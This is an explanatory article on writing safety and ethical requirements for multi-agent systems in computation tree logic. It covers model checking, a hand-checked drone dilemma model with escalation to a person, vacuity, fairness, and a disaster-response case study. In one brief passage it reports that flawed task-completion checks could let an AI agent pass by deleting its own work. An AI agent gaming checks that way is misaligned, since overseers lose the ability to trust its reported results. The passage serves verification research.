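# Writing safety and ethical requirements for multi-agent systems with the temporal operators AG, AF and AX

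## What AG, AF and AX mean and how a computer checks them

Computation tree logic (CTL) is a formal language for stating what can happen and what must happen as a system runs. An engineer writes a requirement as a CTL formula, describes the system as a finite graph of its possible states, and runs a program that tests whether the formula is true in that graph. This test is called model checking. Three CTL operators matter most for requirements about safety and conduct. AG p means that p holds now and at every later moment, whichever way events go. AF p means that, whichever way events go, p holds now or at some later moment. AX p means that p holds in every possible next state.

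The language suits multi-agent systems, in which several programs, robots or vehicles act in one environment and nobody can predict how their actions will combine. A designer may want a guarantee that two vehicles never occupy the same stretch of road, or that a machine hands the decision to a person whenever it faces a dilemma, where no available action satisfies every requirement or is clearly preferred. Both requirements must hold in all possible futures, so a sample of test runs cannot establish them. Model checking can establish them for the graph, and the result applies to the real system only to the extent that the graph describes it correctly.

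Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic to computer science in 1977, when he proposed verifying programs with a logic in which time is a single line of events. In a note on his paper *‘Sometime’ is Sometimes ‘Not Never’*, Leslie Lamport recalls joining a seminar on the subject around 1978, believing it was "abstract nonsense" with no practical use. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson presented CTL, in which time branches, at a workshop in 1981. In *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*, Clarke and Emerson (1982) wanted to generate programs from specifications. The "skeleton" is the part of a concurrent program that determines which process waits for which. Checking existing models later became the more common use.

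### A group of agents as a graph

Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, use a small example in which two robots push a carriage from opposite sides. The carriage can be at position 0, 1 or 2 on a circuit. At each step, each robot either pushes or waits. They push equally hard, so the carriage stays where it is if both push or both wait. If only robot 1 pushes, the carriage moves from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 or from 2 back to 0. If only robot 2 pushes, the carriage moves in the opposite direction.

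Each agent has a local state, which in this example is what the agent can perceive. Robot 1 perceives only the colour of the floor, which is the same at positions 0 and 2, and Robot 2 perceives only the texture, which is the same at positions 0 and 1. The joint state of the system is the tuple of local states, here a colour and a texture. Two colours and two textures would allow four pairs, but only three occur, one for each position. A joint action is a tuple with one action per agent, and a transition function gives the next joint state for each joint state and joint action. Four joint actions are possible at every position of the carriage, but they lead to only three different positions because two of them leave the carriage where it is.

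A CTL model keeps the arrows of this graph and drops the names of the actions. In the carriage example, every position then has an arrow to itself and to each of the others. The model doesn't show which robot caused what, and expressing what one robot could force whatever the other does requires additional, strategic operators.

Some modellers let only one agent move at a time. In *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems*, a lecture course, Ågotnes (2011) labels each arrow with the single agent that causes it. This affects AX, because "next" refers to the next arrow in the model, not the next second on a clock. If one agent meets a hazard and the model allows another to move before it, the next state may contain no response from the agent that met the hazard. A requirement of the form "respond in the next state" then fails even though no agent has been slow. Anyone who writes AX into a requirement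 therefore has to know what the model counts as one step.

Following the arrows from a starting state and drawing every possible successor as a new branch produces an infinite tree. This is the computation tree that gives the logic its name. For the carriage, it has three branches after one step, nine after two, and 3ⁿ after n steps. A path is an infinite route through the tree from its root, and represents one complete possible history of the system. A checker never builds the tree, because the finite graph already contains all the information in it.

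### The truth conditions

Formally, the graph is a Kripke structure, a triple M = (S, R, L), where S is a finite set of states, R is the set of transitions between them, and L labels each state with the atomic statements true in it, such as "the carriage is at position 1". Each state must have at least one successor, so that every path is infinite. A mission that ends therefore needs a final state with a transition back to itself.

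Formulas are built from atomic statements using ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if, then) and temporal operators. Each temporal operator is a path quantifier, A ("on all paths") or E ("on some path"), followed by X (in the next state), F (at some time in the future), G (always, or "globally") or U (until). The conditions in the table follow *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986). In them, s₀ is the present state and s₀, s₁, s₂, … is a path that starts from it.

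| Formula | True at s₀ exactly when | In words |
|---|---|---|
| AX p | p is true at every successor of s₀ | p holds next, whatever happens |
| EX p | p is true at some successor of s₀ | p may hold next |
| AF p | on every path there is an i ≥ 0 with p true at sᵢ | p is inevitable |
| EF p | on some path there is an i ≥ 0 with p true at sᵢ | p is possible |
| AG p | on every path p is true at sᵢ for all i ≥ 0 | p holds always, whatever happens |
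| EG p | on some path p is true at sᵢ for all i ≥ 0 | p could go on holding for ever |
| A[p U q] | on every path there is an i ≥ 0 with q true at sᵢ and p true at all earlier states | q is bound to come, and p holds until it does |
| E[p U q] | on some path there is an i ≥ 0 with q true at sᵢ and p true at all earlier states | q may come, with p holding until it does |

The condition i ≥ 0 includes the present state, so AF p is true if p is true now, and AG p is false if p is false now. AX p depends only on whether p is true in the immediate successors of the present state.

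In AG p, the A ranges over paths and the G over the moments on each path, so p must be true at every moment of every path. AG is often glossed as "for all paths", but that covers only the A, which AF shares. AF p requires p to be true at some moment on every path. Suppose a machine enters its safe state at some point on every path and later leaves it. "The machine is safe on all paths" is then true if it means AF and false if it means AG. A clearer paraphrase of AG p is that p is true in every state the system can reach, because every reachable state lies on some path from the start.

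Each A operator can be written using negation and an E operator. AG p is the same as ¬EF ¬p, AF p is the same as ¬EG ¬p, and AX p is the same as ¬EX ¬p. So AG p fails if p is false in even one reachable state, while AF p fails only if p is false in every state of some endless path. With the carriage at position 0, EF pos1 is true, since robot 1 might push alone. AF pos1 is false, as Jamroga and Penczek point out. One counterexample is the path on which both robots wait forever, which counts even if it seems unlikely, because nothing in the model rules it out.

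Operators can be nested. Ågotnes uses a microwave oven as his running model and expresses "the microwave can only start without error if it is closed" as AG(¬closed → ¬EX(start ∧ ¬error)). The formula means that from any reachable state where the door is open, no next state is one where the oven has started without an error.

### Safety, liveness and three forms of requirement

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties from liveness properties by how one could detect a violation. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs after finitely many steps, and nothing the system does later can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite run can refute it, since the good thing may still happen later. A log file, being finite, can therefore prove that a safety property failed but not that a liveness property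 did.

The basic safety form is AG ¬bad. Ågotnes gives the example AG ¬(c₁ ∧ c₂), where cᵢ means that process i is in its "critical region", the stretch of a program that only one process may execute at a time. His liveness example requires that whenever a process tries to enter its critical region, it eventually does. This has the form AG(trigger → AF response). Without the outer AG, the trigger would be checked only in the starting state, where no process is trying to enter, so the formula would be true regardless of what happened later. Even with the AG, the formula is true if the trigger never occurs.

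AF sets no deadline, so a system that answers every alarm after a million steps still satisfies AG(alarm → AF answer). Where delay is harmful, a designer can use AG(trigger → AX response), which requires the response in every possible next state. This is a safety property, because a trigger followed by one state without the response is enough to violate it. For a longer but still fixed deadline, the designer can nest AX. For example, AG(alarm → AX(answer ∨ AX(answer ∨ AX answer))) requires an answer within three steps of an alarm on every path.

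All three forms can express ethical requirements without any change to the logic. To take invented examples, AG ¬(a person is struck) is a prohibition, AG(dilemma → AF a person is consulted) is a duty to consult someone at some point, and AG(dilemma → AX the vehicle is halted) is a duty to stop in the next step. CTL has no built-in concepts of harm, duty or blame, so the designer supplies all the ethical content by choosing the statements to substitute for "bad", "trigger" and "response" and the states where those statements are true. If the model leaves out states in which the vehicle strikes a person it has not detected, the prohibition can be true in the model even though the real vehicle could still strike someone.

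### How the check runs

Clarke and colleagues illustrate their method with the shared resource just mentioned. Two agents (processes, in their case) take turns using something that only one can use at a time, such as a doorway. An agent is in condition N when it doesn't need the doorway, T when it is trying to enter, and C when it is in the doorway. The joint state TN means that agent 1 is in T and agent 2 is in N, and the other joint states are named the same way. Nine joint states are enough for a solution if the state in which both agents are trying is split into TT1, where agent 1 asked first, and TT2, where agent 2 did. The requirement to test is AG(T₁ → AF C₁), which means that whenever agent 1 is trying to enter, it is bound to do so eventually.

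The program works from the inside of the formula to the outside and marks every state with the parts of the formula that are true there. T₁ and C₁ can be read straight off the labels. AF C₁ takes more thought, and the method rests on an equation. Either p is true now, or AF p is true in all the next states, so the set Z of states where AF p is true satisfies

Z = p ∨ AX Z.

To find Z, the program starts with the empty set and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. In the first round it adds the states where p is true. In each later round it adds the states whose successors are all already in the set. It stops when a round adds nothing. For the doorway, with C₁ as p, the rounds go as follows.

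| State | Possible next states | Round in which the state joins |
|---|---|---|
| CN | NN, CT | 1 |
| CT | NT | 1 |
| TT1 | CT | 2 |
| TN | CN, TT1 | 3 |
| TC | TN | 4 |
| TT2 | TC | 5 |
| NN | TN, NT | never |
| NT | NC, TT2 | never |
| NC | NN, TC | never |

All four states in which agent 1 is trying (TN, TT1, TT2 and TC) have joined, so T₁ → AF C₁ is true in every state and the requirement holds. The three states that never join form a loop from NN to NT to NC and back, in which agent 2 repeatedly tries, enters and leaves while agent 1 never tries. AF C₁ is therefore correctly false in those three states.

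The program has to start from the empty set because the equation has more than one solution. The set of all nine states also satisfies it, since AX Z is true everywhere when Z contains every state. But that solution would count the idle loop as a case in which agent 1 gets through. The correct answer is the smallest solution, called the least fixed point, and building up from the empty set yields it.

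For AG the situation is reversed. AG p is true when p is true now and AG p is true in all the next states, so the equation is

Z = p ∧ AX Z.

The right answer for AG p is the largest solution of its equation, or greatest fixed point, because the empty set is always a solution but a useless one. The program starts with all the states and discards those that lack p or have a successor already discarded. For example, AG ¬C₂ claims that agent 2 never enters the doorway. The program first discards NC and TC. It then discards NT and TT2, since each has an arrow into a discarded state, then NN and CT, then CN and TT1, and finally TN. No states are left, so the claim is false from every state. A test of AG(T₁ → AF C₁) ends at once, because every state satisfies the inner formula. Jamroga and Penczek set out these characterisations for CTL in general, treating AF p as A[true U p], a special case of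 until.

Every round except the last changes the set by at least one state, so the procedure must end. A naive version may sweep the whole graph once per state. Clarke and colleagues avoid this for "until" formulas with a depth-first search, which follows arrows forward from a state until it reaches p. If the search returns to a state on its current route, it has found a loop without p, and AF p is false along that route. The search examines each arrow once for each part of the formula, so the total time is proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the size of the graph (the number of states plus the number of arrows).

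When a requirement fails, the tool looks for a counterexample. For AG p, this is a path to a state without p. For AF p, it is a path that leads into a loop, with p absent throughout. Engineers tend to value the counterexample more than the verdict, since it shows which sequence of events to prevent. In 1986, Clarke and colleagues' checker handled several hundred states in seconds. One of their cases was a protocol with 251 states for sending messages over an unreliable channel. Its requirements at first came out false because the channel loses every message on some paths, so they had to exclude those paths with a fairness constraint. Later tools handle far larger graphs, but the number of joint states can multiply with every agent added to the system, so a running time proportional to the size of the graph can still be long.

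Checking a given graph is a different task from finding out whether any graph could satisfy a set of requirements. Emerson and Clarke describe a procedure for the second task in *Using branching time temporal logic to synthesize synchronization skeletons*. If the requirements are consistent, the procedure constructs a finite model of them, which gives the coordinating part of a program. Otherwise, it shows that they are inconsistent. A designer who has collected rules from several sources might want to run this test first, since no system can satisfy rules that contradict one another. The test takes much more computation than checking a given model. Jamroga and Penczek list it as complete for exponential time, compared with polynomial time for checking.

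### Linear time and CTL*

Pnueli's logic, now called linear temporal logic (LTL), uses X, F, G and U without path quantifiers. An LTL formula is true or false of a single path, and a system satisfies it if all paths from its starting state do. Many requirements can be written equally well in CTL or LTL. For example, AG(p → AF q) in CTL and G(p → F q) in LTL are true of exactly the same systems, because every continuation from a reachable state where p holds is the tail of some path from the start. Requiring q on all these continuations is therefore the same as requiring it after p on all paths.

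AG EF p, which means that p remains possible from every reachable state, has no equivalent in LTL. Ågotnes uses it with "restart" in place of p to mean that the system can always get back to the restart state. In *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited* (1986), Emerson and Halpern proved that the simpler formula EF p has no LTL equivalent, using a two-state model that also works for AG EF p. State s lacks p and has arrows to itself and to t. State t has p and an arrow to itself. AG EF p is true at s because t can be reached from both states. If t is deleted, the only remaining path stays at s forever, and AG EF p becomes false. That path also existed in the larger model, so any LTL formula true of all paths there would remain true after the deletion. No LTL formula can therefore be equivalent to AG EF p.

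This is a natural kind of requirement for the oversight of machines. An invented example is that it always remains possible to switch the system off. The requirement is weak, however, because EF requires only that some path exists, and that path may depend on the cooperation of every agent in the system, including the machine to be switched off.

LTL can express some requirements that CTL cannot. One is FG p, which means that on each path p eventually becomes true and stays true. The obvious CTL translation, AF AG p, is not equivalent to it. The standard counterexample has three states. State a satisfies p and has arrows to itself and to b. State b does not satisfy p and leads only to c. State c satisfies p and leads only to itself. Every path from a either stays at a forever or passes through b once and then stays at c, so p is true from some point on and FG p holds. AF AG p fails because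 it requires every path to reach a state from which p can never become false. The path that stays at a never reaches such a state, since it is always possible to move from a to b. Emerson and Halpern prove that no other CTL formula is equivalent to FG p.

If p stands for "the agents keep the rules", FG p means that every possible history has either no violations or a last one. AF AG p means that the agents will inevitably reach a point after which violation is impossible. The two formulas look similar, but AF AG p is stronger, and a designer who wants that guarantee needs to specify it.

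Researchers once disagreed about which logic is better. Lamport argued in 1980 that linear time suits concurrent programs better, partly because the branching logic he considered could not express fair scheduling. Emerson and Halpern replied that his results compare two particular systems and do not support a general conclusion. They accepted, though, that linear logic is generally adequate for verifying existing programs, where one wants to know what holds on all paths. They proposed CTL*, which allows A or E in front of any LTL formula and so contains both logics. Both A(FG p) and AG EF p are CTL* formulas.

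This freedom makes model checking harder. In the bounds that Jamroga and Penczek report, the time for LTL and CTL* grows linearly with the size of the graph but exponentially with the length of the formula, whereas the time for CTL grows linearly with both. Requirements tend to be short and graphs large, so the exponential growth is often less of a problem than it might seem.

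## A small drone dilemma, written and checked by hand

A model with five states is small enough to check on paper, and it shows most of the ways a requirement about dilemmas can go wrong. The drone and all the formulas about it are invented. The drone patrols a flooded district and sometimes meets a dilemma, which here means a situation where every available action harms somebody. It can then escalate (ask a person) or act alone. The dilemma counts as resolved once the drone has acted.

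| State | Labels | Next states |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | patrol | s0, s1 |
| s1 | dilemma | s2, s4 |
| s2 | dilemma, escalated | s2, s3 |
| s3 | resolved, lesser_harm | s0 |
| s4 | resolved, greater_harm | s0 |

The arrow from s2 to itself represents a step in which the person has not answered yet. The arrow from s1 to s4 represents the drone acting alone and choosing badly. There is no arrow from s2 to s4, so in this model a person who answers always picks the lesser harm. This is a strong assumption about people, and checking the model cannot test it.

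Suppose the designer wants three things:

- the escalation rule, AG((dilemma ∧ ¬escalated) → AX escalated)
- the harm rule, AG ¬greater_harm
- the resolution rule, AG(dilemma → AF resolved)

All three are false at s0. The trigger of the escalation rule is true only in s1, and s1 has a successor, s4, in which "escalated" is false. The counterexample is the path s0, s1, s4. Without the condition ¬escalated, the trigger would also be true in s2, and the rule would fail on the harmless step from s2 to s3, where the person has answered and the request is over.

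The harm rule fails on the same path. The rounds for AG discard s4 first, then s1, s0, s3 and s2 in turn, so the rule is false from every state. It is false even from s2, where the drone has already asked, because the drone later goes back on patrol and may handle its next dilemma alone.

For the resolution rule, round 1 for AF resolved adds s3 and s4. Round 2 adds nothing because s0, s1 and s2 each have a successor outside the set. s2 has itself, s1 has s2, and s0 has both itself and s1. The procedure stops at {s3, s4}, which contains neither dilemma state. The counterexample runs from s0 to s1 to s2 and then stays in s2 for ever, where the drone is waiting for an answer.

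### A person who might never answer

AG EF resolved is nevertheless true. For EF, a state joins the set as soon as one of its successors is in it, so round 2 adds s1 and s2, and round 3 adds s0. The drone can therefore reach a resolution from every state, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

Van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, show that this gap closes under strong fairness of transitions, the assumption that if an arrow is available infinitely often during a run, the system takes it infinitely often. They prove that, under this assumption, every run on a finite graph reaches p exactly when AG EF p is true. They also prove that the assumption is as strong as a probabilistic one, in which every arrow has some fixed positive probability and the run must reach p with probability 1 whatever those probabilities are.

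In the drone model, if the person answers with probability q at each step, the probability that the drone is still waiting after n steps is (1 − q)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. This depends on q staying fixed. If the person's attention fades, so that the chance of an answer is 1/4 at the first step, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the probability that no answer ever comes is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2.

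Van Glabbeek and Höfner doubt that such assumptions are usually justified. In one of their examples, Bob keeps phoning Alice, who at each step either picks up or does something else, such as eating an apple. Every fairness notion in their literature survey implies that she eventually picks up, but she may not want to talk to him. They accept the assumption in special cases such as repeated transmission over an unreliable channel. An operator who has gone off shift seems closer to Alice's case than to that of the unreliable channel.

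### Repairing the model

The first repair is to delete the arrow from s1 to s4. The only successor of s1 is then s2, so the escalation rule is true. The harm rule is also true, because no arrow now leads to s4. This change is easy to make in the model, but the real drone needs software that cannot act alone in a dilemma, and somebody has to build that software and show that it matches the model.

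The resolution rule is still false because of the loop at s2. One remedy is a fairness constraint, which *FAIRNESS declarations*, a page in the manual of the model checker NuSMV, defines as a formula that the tool assumes to be true infinitely often. "On all paths" and "on some path" then refer only to paths that meet this assumption. A suitable constraint for the drone is ¬(dilemma ∧ escalated), meaning that the drone is not waiting. It excludes paths that stay in s2 for ever, and the only way out of s2 is to s3, so the resolution rule becomes true.

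Choosing "resolved" as the constraint instead would be a mistake, because it would also exclude the path on which the drone patrols forever without trouble. AF resolved would then be true even in s0, as if every patrol had to run into a dilemma. Van Glabbeek and Höfner discuss a system with the same structure, in which one loop may run forever but another, entered after incurring a cost, must end so that the benefit follows. They attach the fairness assumption only to the exit that must occur.

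Even the better constraint can hide a fault. Suppose the radio link is broken, so the arrow from s2 to s3 is missing. Every path through s1 then ends in the loop at s2, and the constraint excludes all of these paths. Because no fair path starts from s1 or s2, AF resolved is true in both states, and the resolution rule is true of a drone that can never receive an answer. Van Glabbeek and Höfner call a result that depends on fairness a conditional guarantee, and here the condition can never be met.

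A timeout makes the assumption unnecessary. The designer replaces the loop at s2 with an arrow to a new state s5, labelled "resolved", in which the drone stops waiting and lands on the nearest clear ground. It then returns from s5 to patrol. The rounds for AF resolved now reach more states.

| Round | States that join |
|---|---|
| 1 | s3, s4, s5 |
| 2 | s2 |
| 3 | s1 |
| never | s0 |

Both dilemma states are in the set, so the resolution rule is true whatever the person does. The stronger requirement AG(dilemma → AX(resolved ∨ AX resolved)), which sets a deadline of two steps, is also true. A designer who wants a longer wait can put a chain of waiting states before s5, each with one arrow to s3 and one to the next state.

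The drawback is that the designer has to decide what the drone does when no answer comes, and how much harm that causes. If a forced landing might cause the greater harm, the model needs a second timeout state labelled with the greater harm, and the harm rule fails again. I expect the timeout to be worth this drawback for a drone over a flood, where people in the water can't rely on an answer that comes "eventually".

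The resolution rule is also not enough on its own. If we put the arrow from s1 to s4 back into the timeout model, s1 still joins in round 3, because s2 and s4 are both in the set by then. If we also delete the arrow from s1 to s2, the drone never asks anyone and always does the greater harm, but the resolution rule is still true. The harm rule is true even of a drone that waits in s2 for ever, so a designer needs both rules. AG(dilemma → AF lesser_harm) cannot replace them, because the drone could do the greater harm now and still satisfy AF by doing the lesser harm in a later dilemma. All of this assumes that the outcomes have already been ranked as "lesser" and "greater" harm, which is a separate task.

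### Vacuous truth

Suppose we delete the arrow from s0 to s1 in the original model and leave its faults in place. The drone then patrols for ever, and the escalation and resolution rules are both true because their triggers never occur. The harm rule is true too. A designer who looked only at these results would conclude that the drone handles dilemmas correctly. Checking EF dilemma exposes the problem, because the formula is false in this model and true in the original.

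*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) uses a formula of the same form, AG(req → AF ack), as its example. It cites researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They also found that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

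The general test is to replace part of a formula and see whether the verdict can change. If AF resolved occurs once in a true formula, and the formula stays true with "false" in its place, then AF resolved played no part in the result. In the resolution rule, this replacement gives AG(dilemma → false), which is the same as AG ¬dilemma, the negation of EF dilemma. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes the same check for requirements with time limits, using a new formula for the claim that the precondition never happens.

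The check should use the escalation rule's whole trigger, "dilemma ∧ ¬escalated". If the drone's software escalated every dilemma to a person the moment it arose, the model would go straight from s0 to s2. EF dilemma would still be true, but EF(dilemma ∧ ¬escalated) would be false, so the rule would be vacuous.

Vacuous checks also occur in current software for AI agents. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined automatic checks on whether an agent had finished its task. They found 47 that passed when what they were meant to check was absent, so an agent could pass one by deleting its own work. The checks had shipped after review, but they came from the researchers' own catalogue, so the number is weak evidence of how common the fault is elsewhere.

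### AX when drones take turns

Suppose a second drone flies back and forth between two places, p and q, and only one drone moves at each step. The first drone follows the repaired model, so its only move from s1 is to ask a person. From the joint state (s1, p), the first drone's move leads to (s2, p), but the second drone's move leads to (s1, q), where the first drone has not yet asked. Both are next states, so the escalation rule is false.

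In *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019), a stuttering step is one in which a process stays put while others move. Adding such steps can change the truth of a formula that contains the next-time operator X, but not of a linear-time formula without it. Lamport's criticism of X led researchers to study versions of CTL and CTL* that omit it, according to *Computing Stuttering Simulations* (2009). *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) also uses a logic without X for agents that take turns.

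The restriction is easy to miss. *Semantic Fusion* (Zaichyk, 2026) proves that, if updates are delivered reliably, the behaviour of an agent with a partial view of a shared memory matches the relevant part of the whole system's behaviour, apart from stuttering. A corollary carries temporal formulas over from the whole system to the agent. The main text states this corollary for any LTL or CTL* formula, but a footnote excludes CTL* formulas with X. The corollary therefore does not cover a rule of the form "respond in the next state".

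An until formula repairs the drone's escalation rule:

AG((dilemma ∧ ¬escalated) → A[¬resolved U escalated]).

The formula requires that the drone asks a person at some point and that no resolution comes first. It is false in the original model, because the drone can go from s1 to s4 without asking, and true in the repaired model with one drone. With two drones, the second drone no longer breaks the rule by moving first, but if its moves go on for ever, the first drone never gets to ask and the rule fails. *NuSMV 2.7 Tutorial* (Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues) points out that the tool may never choose a given process, and adds a fairness constraint under which each process runs infinitely often.

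Such a constraint may not be enough if the drones share a resource. In the tutorial's example, a shared variable called a semaphore controls entry to a critical region. Both processes run infinitely often, yet AG(entering → AF critical) is false for the first process. NuSMV's counterexample is a loop in which the first process runs only while the other is in the critical region. If the drones shared a single radio channel to the operator, the first drone could similarly fail to reach the operator because it got its turn only while the other was using the channel.

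If each drone has its own channel, a weaker assumption than fairness is enough. Van Glabbeek and Höfner call it justness. Under justness, once an action is available, at least one of the components it needs eventually takes part in some action. The first drone needs only its own radio to ask for help, so activity elsewhere cannot block the request forever. If the drones share a channel, the second drone can keep using it, and justness does not guarantee that the first drone ever gets to ask.

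The until formula, like AF, sets no deadline. A designer who wants to keep the promptness of AX can label each state with the drone that moved last and require AG((dilemma ∧ ¬escalated) → AX(moved₁ → escalated)), where "dilemma" and "escalated" refer to the first drone. The first drone's next move must then be to escalate, however many moves the other drone makes first. The formula needs no fairness constraint, but it also holds if the first drone never gets to move again.

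### Duties that conflict

Suppose a rescue helicopter approaches while the drone is relaying radio messages for people on a roof. One rule requires the drone to be on the ground in the next state, and another requires it to be in the air. With a for "on the ground" and b for "in the air", the requirements are:

1. AG(dilemma → AX a)
2. AG(dilemma → AX b)
3. AG ¬(a ∧ b)

Together they imply AG ¬dilemma. Suppose that some reachable state s is a dilemma. Every state in a Kripke structure has a successor, so s has at least one, t. By the two duties, a and b are both true in t. But t is also reachable, so a and b cannot both be true there. This is a contradiction, so no reachable state is a dilemma.

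A system can therefore meet all three requirements only if the dilemma never arises, in which case the two duties hold vacuously. If the dilemma can arise, at least one requirement is false and the checker returns a counterexample. Emerson and Clarke's synthesis procedure would report no inconsistency for the three formulas alone, since a drone that never meets the dilemma satisfies them. With EF dilemma added, the procedure would report one, because no model satisfies all four formulas.

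The proof depends on every state having a successor. A dilemma state with no successor would satisfy both AX a and AX b, because there would be no next state to check. Cavada and colleagues warn that NuSMV's input language allows a designer to write such dead ends by accident, and that these dead ends can make specifications vacuously true. A model in which the mission stops at the dilemma could therefore satisfy all three requirements with the conflict unresolved.

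The conflict also depends on both duties being immediate. With AF in place of AX, the drone can land first and take off again afterwards. This no longer works if the acts are irreversible. If a and b each stay true once they become true, every path from the dilemma reaches a state where both are true, which the third requirement forbids. With EX in place of AX, the formulas express two options instead of two duties, and they are consistent as long as the dilemma has one successor for each. If both duties are immediate, the designer has to weaken one of them, for example by ranking the principles behind them.

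### Reading a counterexample

A false verdict can mislead as easily as a vacuously true one. D'Souza, Rao and colleagues (2018) modelled two agents that bargain over resources in *Modeling & Verification of a Multi-Agent Argumentation System using NuSMV*. One agent makes an offer, and the other accepts, refuses or challenges it. After a challenge, the first agent argues its case. D'Souza and colleagues wrote three formulas as negations of the properties they wanted. NuSMV found all three false and produced a trace for each.

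A single path can refute a claim about all paths but, as Cavada and colleagues note, cannot prove one. Each trace therefore shows that a behaviour is possible. The formulas in the last column below state the desired properties directly and are not in the paper.

| Formula tested, in simplified notation | What its failure establishes | Direct statement of the property |
|---|---|---|
| AG(offer → AF ¬(accept ∨ refuse ∨ challenge)) | On some path, the other agent is accepting, refusing or challenging from the offer onwards | AG(offer → AF(accept ∨ refuse ∨ challenge)) |
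| AG(accept → AG ¬transferred) | On some path, a transfer follows an acceptance | AG(accept → AF transferred) |
| AG(complete → AF ¬(no challenge ∧ no argument)) | On some path, no challenge or argument follows completion | AG(complete → AG(no challenge ∧ no argument)) |

D'Souza and colleagues draw stronger conclusions from the traces. For instance, they write that after an acceptance "the resource has to migrate", which is a claim about every path. This claim may well be true of their model, but the failure of the negated formula doesn't establish it.

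The same inference would be badly wrong for the drone. In the original model, AG ¬lesser_harm is false because on the trace s0, s1, s2, s3 the drone asks a person and then does the lesser harm. But the model also contains the path s0, s1, s4, on which the drone asks nobody and does the greater harm.

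## Human and drone teams in disaster response

When drones and people search a disaster area together, a failure in one drone changes what everyone else should do. In *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives*, Abeywickrama and Ramchurn (2023) used AG, AF and AX to write rules for such situations and tested them on a model of two rescue teams. The article builds on preliminary results that Abeywickrama, Cirstea and Ramchurn published in 2019, adding several dilemmas, a way of explaining decisions and a larger model.

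The people in the model have titles from the emergency services, where "bronze" is the operational level and "silver" the tactical one. Bronze commanders watch the video from their drones and can change routes or take manual control. A silver commander at the base station creates tasks and orders launches and landings. A planning agent, a program on the base station's server, assigns drones to targets according to travel time and fuel. The first team has two drones, two bronze commanders, a silver commander and a planning agent. The second has one of each. The teams share an environment, which the model checker MCMAS also treats as an agent, so there are 11 agents in total.

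Abeywickrama and Ramchurn define a dilemma as a situation in which the available choices are "not unambiguously preferred over one another". They add that every choice does some harm, even if only to the drone. In their opening example, a drone above a football stadium during a match has a few seconds of battery left. It can crash into the stadium and hurt players and spectators, or climb above 500 feet and hit a small passenger aircraft.

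### How MCMAS represents a team

MCMAS is a model checker for multi-agent systems. The engineer writes a separate four-part description of each person, drone and program in ISPL (Interpreted Systems Programming Language), and MCMAS combines the descriptions into one graph.

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local states | The conditions the agent can be in | A drone can be in OnGround, MoveTowardsTask or AboveSafeAltitude |
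| Actions | What the agent can do | A bronze commander can perform requestManualControl |
| Protocol | The actions available in each local state | In OnGround, a drone can perform receiveLaunchCommand or launchMission |
| Evolution function | The next local state, given the present one and the actions of all agents | After requestManualControl, the commander goes from MonitorVideoFeed to ManualControlRequest |

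At each step, every agent performs one action that its protocol allows. If the protocol allows several, MCMAS follows each on a separate branch. The evolution functions then update all the local states at once, so AX refers to the state after every agent has acted. This avoids the problem AX caused for the two turn-taking drones in the previous section.

Local states are private, so a commander's evolution function can't refer to the drone's local state. It can refer to the drone's action, because all actions in ISPL are public, and to some variables of the environment agent, which tracks shared conditions such as wind, rain and visibility. A commander can therefore respond to a drone's emergency in the next state only if an action or an environment variable reveals the emergency at once. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn question whether instant observation is realistic, and say they rely on it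 only where agents must coordinate. It seems least realistic for a drone that has lost contact with its base, which is one of their main cases. A real commander would learn of the problem later, by inferring it from the drone's silence.

The rest of an ISPL file gives the initial states, the groups of agents, any fairness constraints and the formulas to test. It also has an "evaluation" part, where the engineer defines the atomic statements that appear in the formulas. For example, the engineer can define UAV1_Standby as true whenever the first drone's local state is Standby. (UAV stands for "unmanned aerial vehicle".)

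Theorists call a model of this kind an interpreted system. Because it keeps each agent's local state separate, it can represent what an agent knows as well as what will happen. The formula K(i, p) means that agent i knows p. It is true in a joint state if p is true in every reachable joint state where i has the same local state. In the earlier carriage example, Robot 1 perceives the same colour whether the carriage is at position 0 or 2, so when the carriage is at position 0, the robot doesn't know where it is.

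### Ethical dilemmas and the two principles

Four of the dilemmas concern what a drone should hit, damage or risk.

| Dilemma | Options |
|---|---|
| Lost communication | Wait; crash into an empty field if there is one; hit infrastructure or vehicles on the ground; hit something in the air; hit animals; hit people |
| Failing battery above a stadium | Crash into the stadium; climb and hit a passenger aircraft |
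| Low battery, with time for an emergency landing but no empty field | Land among people; land among animals; land on infrastructure such as a road with power lines |
| Intruder still on a collision course after evasive action | Hit it head-on; hit infrastructure; break a safety rule such as the 500-foot limit |

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn adapt a formal definition from earlier work by Lindner, Bentzen and colleagues on robots that reason about ethics. An ethical dilemma consists of a set of actions A, a set of consequences C, a utility function u and a set W of options, which are the permitted actions. Each action a has exactly one consequence, c(a), and u assigns an integer to each consequence. A negative integer means some harm, and zero or more means none. One of two principles then determines which actions are permitted:

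- Utilitarian: a is permitted exactly when u(c(a)) ≥ u(c(b)) for every available action b.
- Do-no-harm: a is permitted exactly when u(c(a)) ≥ 0.

The utilitarian principle always permits at least one action, since some utility on a finite list must be the highest. But if every choice in a dilemma does some harm, then every utility is negative and do-no-harm forbids them all. The drone with the failing battery will still come down somewhere, and do-no-harm can permit any landing only if the engineer counts some kind of damage, such as damage to the drone itself, as zero.

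When communication is lost, the utilitarian ranking puts a crash that harms only the drone above further waiting. In the model, "waiting" means waiting beyond a reasonable time while nobody knows where the drone is.

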